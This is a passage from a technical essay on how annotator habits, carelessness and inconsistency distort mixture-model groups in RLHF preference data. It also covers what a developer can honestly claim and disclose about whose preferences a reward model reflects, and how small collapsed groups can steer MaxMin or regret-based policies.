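A group can pass all four tests and still reflect a habit rather than a preference. Suppose everyone sees the same pairs in the same order, and some annotators always pick the first answer to save time. Their choices are identical, so EM will find them from many starting points. The group remains when a member is removed, predicts held-out choices perfectly and will probably recur among new annotators.

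If the order is random for each annotator, a reward model given only the text of the answers has no information about which one came first, so the same habit produces choices that look random. The model may fit these choices exactly in training, but it will predict only about half of the held-out ones correctly.

Annotators differ in such habits. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which collected expert judgements of aesthetic quality, individual annotators chose option A between 52.8% and 70.0% of the time. They differed more in their ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, where between 10% and 81% of an annotator's scores were 1 or 5. However, an uneven rate doesn't prove a habit. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found a 5.1% difference in favour of the second response, but points out that stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

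Some feedback comes from AI judges, which can strongly favor a text because of its position. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 runs in which language models chose between two texts. They chose the first text between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the run. This habit was not always stable. GPT-3.5 chose the first film summary 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another on the same day.

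Showing an annotator the same pair of answers again later, in the opposite order, separates position habit from preference. An annotator with a preference tends to pick the same answer both times, while one with a position habit picks the same position. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested twelve AI judges this way. The judges chose the first position in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons and the second position in both orders for 4.2%.

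The results can also measure how much each factor matters. Let s(A, B) be the log-odds of picking the first answer when A comes first, and s(B, A) the same when B comes first. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) splits such scores into two parts:

content = ½ [ s(A, B) − s(B, A) ], order = ½ [ s(A, B) + s(B, A) ].

Suppose a group's members pick the first answer 90% of the time when A comes first and 70% of the time when B does. The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.85, so the content part is 0.67 and the order part is 1.52. The members prefer A, but the order affects their choices more. An order effect also made the paper's first evaluator model appear 94.9% accurate, because the preferred reply always came first in the test. When the researchers swapped the replies, the model chose whichever came first in 75.8% of pairs.

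For ratings, a similar check is to convert each annotator's scores into comparisons between answers. Someone who scores everything ten points lower, or uses only half the scale, still ranks the answers in the same order. A group that appears in the scores but not in the comparisons probably reflects how its members use the scale.

### Careless annotators

Survey researchers fit mixture models to find people who answer without reading. *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding* (Uglanova, Nagy and Ulitzsch, 2026) uses a model with two groups. Attentive people's answers depend on what each question says, while careless people's answers depend only on which options they tend to tick. Reversed questions make the groups easier to separate, because someone who agrees with both a statement and its opposite is probably not reading. Swapped pairs serve the same purpose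 in AI feedback.

Uglanova and colleagues applied the model to five personality scales that 2,076 people had completed on four online platforms. The model classified 62.4% of them as attentive on all five scales and 8.4% as careless on all five. Carelessness can therefore be a stable trait, and a group that reappears on new questions may still consist of careless annotators. The size of the careless group also depends on where researchers recruit. On the extraversion scale, the model classified 12% of people from Prolific and 53% of people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk as careless.

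Attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular option, correlated only weakly with this classification (0.11 to 0.20). An annotator can pass the checks and still answer many other questions carelessly. The classification may also be wrong. Uglanova and colleagues warn that people with extreme traits may be more likely to look like straightliners, who give the same answer to every question. Removing everyone in the careless group could therefore remove a real minority with strong views.

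Very repetitive answers can also disrupt the fit. In one set of simulations, *A Beta Mixture Model for Careless Respondent Detection* compared a standard mixture model with one designed for sliding-scale answers. When careless answers were overly consistent, the standard model converged 51% of the time and the sliding-scale model 93%.

Some annotators may use a language model to do the work. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) develops a way to detect unreliable labellers, using data that include comparisons of AI answers. Several annotators who use the same model could form a consistent group that shares the model's preferences, including its tendency to favour answers in one position.

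### Asking the same question twice

Some annotators read carefully but have no stable opinion to report. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in PRISM, where some people happened to rate the same content more than once. In 136 pairs of ratings, one annotator gave very similar content scores at least 15 points apart. In 44 of those pairs, the prompt, response and model were the same.

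One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave the same accurate explanation of whether people can bury a geocache 89 and then 15. The researchers sorted the 44 cases by their probable cause:

| Probable cause | Cases | Average difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | 36.5 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | 33.1 |
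| Misreading or confusion about the task | 4 | 31.0 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | 22.0 |

An example of the second kind is a neutral answer to whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one person rated both 87 and 54. The same person could find it balanced on one occasion and evasive on another.

These 44 cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often. Ghafouri and colleagues selected them because the scores differed by at least 15 points, which excludes everyone who gave consistent ratings, so the percentages in each category don't describe annotators in general. The classification also relied on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, which is why all 18 cases with greetings and similar exchanges ended up in the first category.

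Unstable answers matter most for small groups, because a collapsed component also fits labels that its members would not give again. Before treating such a group as a real minority, the analyst can ask its members to repeat some comparisons a few days later without seeing their earlier answers. If they often reverse their choices, the group's rewards reflect how they happened to answer that day more than their lasting preferences. Consistent answers do not prove that the group has different preferences, since its members may only read the instructions differently, for example by always taking "helpful" to mean "informative".

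Inconsistency can look like a shared value. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings by 100 people, annotators with above-median inconsistency rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the others did. Fitting a mixture to those ratings might produce a "permissive" group made up largely of inconsistent raters. The scale may explain part of the difference in ratings, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Repeated ratings of the same prompts would show whether the group's low scores are stable.

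## Saying who a reward model was trained on

Suppose a developer fits three groups to the choices of 1,000 annotators and announces that its reward model was trained on people who want detail (60%), people who want brevity (39%) and people who want answers in verse (1%). The announcement combines four claims:

1. The groups are stable, so a new fit would produce them again.
2. They reflect preferences, not habits or guesses.
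3. Each preference belongs to a recognizable kind of person.
4. The reward model learned from the groups in those proportions.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and a collapsed group can make any of them false.

### Evidence for each claim

Refitting the model and testing it on held-out choices help show whether a group is stable, but new annotators provide the strongest evidence. The detail and brevity groups have hundreds of members, so a second sample of 1,000 people should contain both. If the verse group is a collapsed component, its name refers only to ten people in one dataset, and a fit to the second sample will produce a different small group or none.

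To show that a rating reflects a preference, researchers have to ask the annotator again. Ghafouri and colleagues found 136 pairs of conflicting ratings in PRISM, which were 20% of the cases in which one annotator scored very similar content twice. In PluriHarms, 16.7% of paired ratings of prompts with the same meaning but different wording differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. Such instability affects what a reward model learns. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

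They propose repeating items on another day and in another order, rewording some items, and checking whether an annotator takes the same side on different items about the same value. A developer who skips these checks and names a group by reading its highest-scoring answers can easily be misled, because a component that fits ten people's choices exactly also fits their mistakes, and its highest-scoring answers may share a theme by chance.

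To say what kinds of people are in a group, a developer needs background data, such as age, country or occupation, and enough members to compare. Suppose 30% of all annotators are under 30. A random group of ten has a 5% chance of including six or more people under 30. If the developer checks 20 unrelated traits that are equally common, there is a 62% chance that at least one looks this overrepresented. A one-person group is the extreme case, since every trait of that person describes 100% of the group. Some real patterns in the labels also don't match any demographic trait. In PluriHarms, demographic, ideological and psychological variables explained almost none of the differences in consistency between annotators, so a group of inconsistent raters would not match any familiar category.

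Supporting the claim about proportions requires the training record, because a fitted share is a fraction of annotators, while a reward model learns from labels. Suppose the 600 people in the detail group made ten choices each, the 390 in the brevity group made 30 each, and the ten in the verse group made 500 each. The groups would then have supplied 26%, 52% and 22% of the labels. Developers may also filter labels, reweight them or add other datasets.

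If the developer trained one reward model on the pooled choices, the mixture fit played no part in the training. The reward model would be the same whether the analyst fitted two groups, five, or three with one collapsed. In that case, "trained on groups A, B and C" describes the data, and the description is only as accurate as the fit.

### Three levels of access

How much of this an outsider can check depends on what the developer kept and is willing to share:

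| Evidence available | What an auditor can test | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Labels with annotator identifiers and background data | Whether groups recur, predict new choices and differ in background | Whether people would repeat their choices, unless some comparisons appear twice; the proportions used in training, unless the developer shares the record |
| Anonymous comparisons | How choices split on each kind of pair, and whether a single reward function fits them | Which choices came from the same person, and so any grouping of people |
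| The finished reward model | How it scores any answer | Who the annotators were, how many there were and whether they disagreed |

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that, with two or more types of user, anonymous comparisons aren't enough to determine even which of two answers has the higher average reward. For example, the earlier answer that won 51% of comparisons had a negative average utility, but the same data could come from people who all slightly prefer it.

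The paper also proves that methods that minimize an average loss over the data, such as maximum likelihood, cannot learn from anonymous data how much rewards vary between types. In the simplest example, two halves of the annotators have opposite preferences, and their pooled data look like data from indifferent annotators.

Linking just two labels to each annotator makes it possible to estimate how much annotators differ. The paper's method trains a second model to predict how one annotator will choose in two comparisons. Let p be an annotator's probability of picking the first answer in some pair. If both comparisons use that pair, the second model's predicted probability that the annotator picks the first answer both times is the average of p² across annotators. Subtracting the square of the average p gives the variance of p. If half the annotators have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1, the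 variance is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16.

To convert this to a variance in reward, the method divides by the squared slope of σ, which gives 0.16 / 0.25² = 2.6. This is below the true value of 4.8 because the conversion is accurate only for weak preferences. Even an exact variance would measure only how much annotators differ, not which of them differ or how many types there are.

### Why a single reward model hides the mixture

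A reward model gives each answer one number, and many different populations of annotators can lead to the same numbers. A small group barely affects these numbers. If everyone judges a pair and the verse group reverses all its choices, the share of choices favouring one answer changes by at most one percentage point. When the split is near 60–40, that moves the fitted reward difference by about 0.04.

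Annotators' choices can show a mix of annotator types that can't be detected from the reward model trained on them. Suppose half the annotators prefer answer A to answer B by 3 units of reward and are indifferent between B and C. The other half are indifferent between A and B and prefer B to C by 3. In the pooled choices, A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C 95% of the time. Under a single Bradley-Terry model, the first two figures would imply 88% for the third. An auditor who has the choices can see this mismatch, although it could also mean that the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong. The mismatch can't be seen from the reward model alone, because the model gives each answer one number, so the difference between A and C always equals the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C.

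An auditor also cannot infer the groups' shares from the model's ranking of answers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* restates a result that, with enough data, a pooled fit ranks answers by their Borda count. This is the probability that a random annotator prefers the answer to a random alternative from the dataset, so it depends on which alternatives the developer included. In one of the paper's examples, half the population gives three answers rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half gives them 3, 9 and 4. When the third answer makes up 2% of the alternatives and the other two are equally common, the pooled fit ranks the second answer above the first. At 4%, the order reverses, although the groups' rewards and shares have not changed.

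The effect also appears with real opinions. The researchers estimated rewards from answers to 1,519 questions in Pew surveys of the American public. Changing the mix of alternatives could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. They conclude that developers should treat a trained policy as a tool for making decisions, not as a representation of what a population values.

### Audits of finished reward models

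Researchers can still ask whose opinions a reward model's scores resemble. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven open reward models from 2023 to score every answer option for a set of survey questions. It converted each model's scores into probabilities and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups to 493 Pew survey questions, and with the answers of PRISM's participants to a separate set of questions. An alignment of 1 means that the model's distribution over answers exactly matches that of the people it is compared with.

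Alignment varied more between models than between groups. Alignment with PRISM's participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. But the order of the groups was similar from model to model, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the Pew questions. The models aligned best with people from the American South and people with less formal education.

The alignment score does not establish that Southerners supplied the training labels, because it depends on the size of the reward differences as well as their direction. If a group splits 60–40 on a question with two options, a model whose reward for the majority's option is higher by 0.1 gives that option a probability of 52% and gets an alignment of 0.92. A model whose reward for the same option is higher by 3 gives it 95% and gets 0.65. Any model with small reward differences will also look closest to groups whose answers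 are evenly spread. That alone could make several models rank the groups similarly, whoever their annotators were.

Elle also added a description of a person from a given group to the prompt, to see whether this would move the scores towards that group's opinions. The effects were small (0.06 to 0.15), and most models matched the groups better without the description. Prompting is therefore not a reliable way to recover group preferences from a reward model.

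Some of a reward model's values come from the language model it started as. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had the models score the possible one-word answers to 54 variations of prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the scores for words about agency (such as "success" and "skills") with those for words about communion (such as "love" and "friends").

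Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). On average, the ten highest-scoring words of a Gemma-based model included five about communion and none about agency, while those of a Llama-based model included 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency. One developer trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data. The top answer was a variant of "Love" for the Gemma version and of "Freedom" for the Llama version.

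Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that the original language models gave to these words before reward-model training. They also trained their own reward models from both base models, using identical data and settings for both, and the difference persisted when they varied the source and amount of data.

An auditor who saw "Freedom" ranked first might infer that the annotators were individualists, when the base model was responsible. But in earlier work that Christian and colleagues cite, the base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently reward models ranked words, so annotators could still have a large influence. One-word answers also differ greatly from the long replies that reward models usually score.

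A developer can test whether a reward model learned a value from a particular group of annotators by training two reward models from the same base, one with the group's labels and one without, and comparing their scores. For a group as small as 1%, the developer would have to repeat both runs several times, because ordinary variation between runs could be larger than the group's effect.

### When a small group steers the policy

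Ten mistaken annotators out of 1,000 do little harm in a pooled reward model, but they can do much more in methods that protect the worst-off group. MaxMin-RLHF trains a single policy to maximize the lowest average reward of any group. In each round, it computes every group's average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise the lowest one, regardless of that group's share of the annotators.

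A MaxMin policy can help real minorities. Chakraborty and colleagues tested one on simulated users, some who wanted explanations for schoolchildren and others who wanted explanations for experts. With GPT-4 as the judge, its answers beat the original model's 57.5% of the time for the first group and 60.0% for the second. A policy trained on one reward model, with ten times as many users in the first group, won 55.1% and 45.1% of the time.

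But comparing the groups' rewards requires a common scale. Since choices identify only reward differences, an analyst has to fix the zero point by convention, as Liu and colleagues note. Chakraborty and colleagues describe no step that does this for separately trained reward models. The size of the differences is also a problem, because in a Bradley-Terry model it measures how predictable a group's choices are, not how much its members care.

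EM-DPO's aggregation step instead uses regret, which is the average reward a group would get from its own policy minus the average reward it gets from the shared policy. Chidambaram and colleagues compute both averages from the implicit rewards of the group's own policy and minimize the largest regret of any group. Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards raises both averages equally, so regret doesn't depend on the zero point, though it still depends on the size of the differences between rewards.

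Suppose the policy can give a detailed, a brief or a rhyming answer, and the verse group is a collapsed component with large reward differences:

| Group | Share | Detailed | Brief | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 60% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Brevity | 39% | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Verse | 1% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The next table shows how often the best policy gives each answer under different rules. For simplicity, it leaves out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. That penalty would make the changes smaller.

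| Rule | Detailed | Brief | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward, weighted by share | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| MaxMin, rewards as above | 43% | 43% | 13% |
| MaxMin, 10 added to all the verse group's rewards | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| MaxMin, 10 subtracted from all the verse group's rewards | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Smallest maximum regret | 9% | 9% | 83% |
| Smallest maximum regret, verse group's 10 raised to 100 | 1% | 1% | 98% |

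Adding 10 to all the verse group's rewards, or subtracting 10 from them, changes none of the group's choice probabilities, but it switches the MaxMin policy between no rhymes and only rhymes. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves a general version of this that rules out MaxMin. Under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, possibly plus a constant, gives the same ranking for every set of rewards consistent with the choices.

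A developer could set the zero point by measuring each group's gain over the original model. If that model gives each answer a third of the time, no policy in the example benefits all three groups, so MaxMin would leave the model unchanged, and a collapsed group of ten would block any improvement for the other 990.

Minimizing regret makes the policy rhyme more as the verse group's reward differences grow, and in a collapsed component they can grow without limit. Rescaling every group's rewards to run from 0 to 1 removes that growth, but the policy would still rhyme 43% of the time. A developer might accept this in fairness to a real minority, but with a collapsed group it leaves 990 people worse off and benefits nobody. The average isn't completely safe either, because it favours rhymes for everyone once the verse group's reward difference exceeds 159. In the earlier example of Eva's one-person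 group, exact M-steps pushed the difference to 634.

Chidambaram and colleagues' experiments used a less vulnerable version of EM-DPO's aggregation. It trains on all annotators' choices and multiplies each person's data by the current weight of that person's group. The group weights start equal, so ten people out of 1,000 begin with 1% of the total influence, assuming equal numbers of labels. A group's weight then rises with its regret. With the published settings of 20 rounds and a learning rate of 0.01 for the weights, the verse group's influence reaches only about 4% if the weights accumulate over rounds and its regret stays 7 above the others'. That gap is larger than any regret in the published results. Another version, which only mixes the groups' finished policies, does not use their shares and behaves like the regret rows in the table.

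Those experiments also show how an unnecessary group can receive protection. The simulated population in the personality-phrase test had three personalities, but Chidambaram and colleagues fitted four groups and report a regret for each, so at least one group doesn't match a distinct personality. The aggregation step can't separate that group from the others and counts its regret in the same way.

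Neither paper reports a collapsed group. In the clean test of MaxMin-RLHF, every user ended up in the right group, so no group collapsed there. Chidambaram and colleagues do not publish the fitted shares or responsibilities for EM-DPO, so readers could not detect a collapse from their results. The calculation in the verse example shows that the harm is possible, but how often it happens in practice is unknown.

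### What to disclose

A developer who describes a reward model's annotators as groups should publish enough for others to check all four claims:

- **Annotators and labels:** how the developer recruited the annotators, how many labels each one gave, and whether each identifier stands for one person.
- **The fit:** the number of groups and how the developer chose it, any floors, penalties or priors, the number of starting points, and how many of them produced each group.
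- **Each group's size:** its share, its effective number of members, the largest individual responsibilities and its number of labels.
- **Signs of collapse:** each group's smallest variance or the size of its reward weights, and whether longer training changes them.
- **Predictions:** each group's accuracy on held-out choices next to the pooled model's accuracy on the same choices, with margins of error that treat people, not choices, as the units.
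- **Consistency:** how often each group's members repeat their choices when the wording or order changes.
- **Background:** every trait the developer compared with the groups, including those that showed no difference.
- **Exclusions:** the annotators, labels and fitted groups that the developer removed, and the reasons.
- **Training:** the base model, the weight each group's labels received, and whether the final reward model used the groups at all.
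- **Aggregation:** the rule for combining groups, the zero point and scale of their rewards, and how the final policy changes when the developer leaves out each small group.

A table of ages and countries may be enough to identify the people in a group of three, so the developer should publish the group's size and test results but withhold its members' backgrounds.
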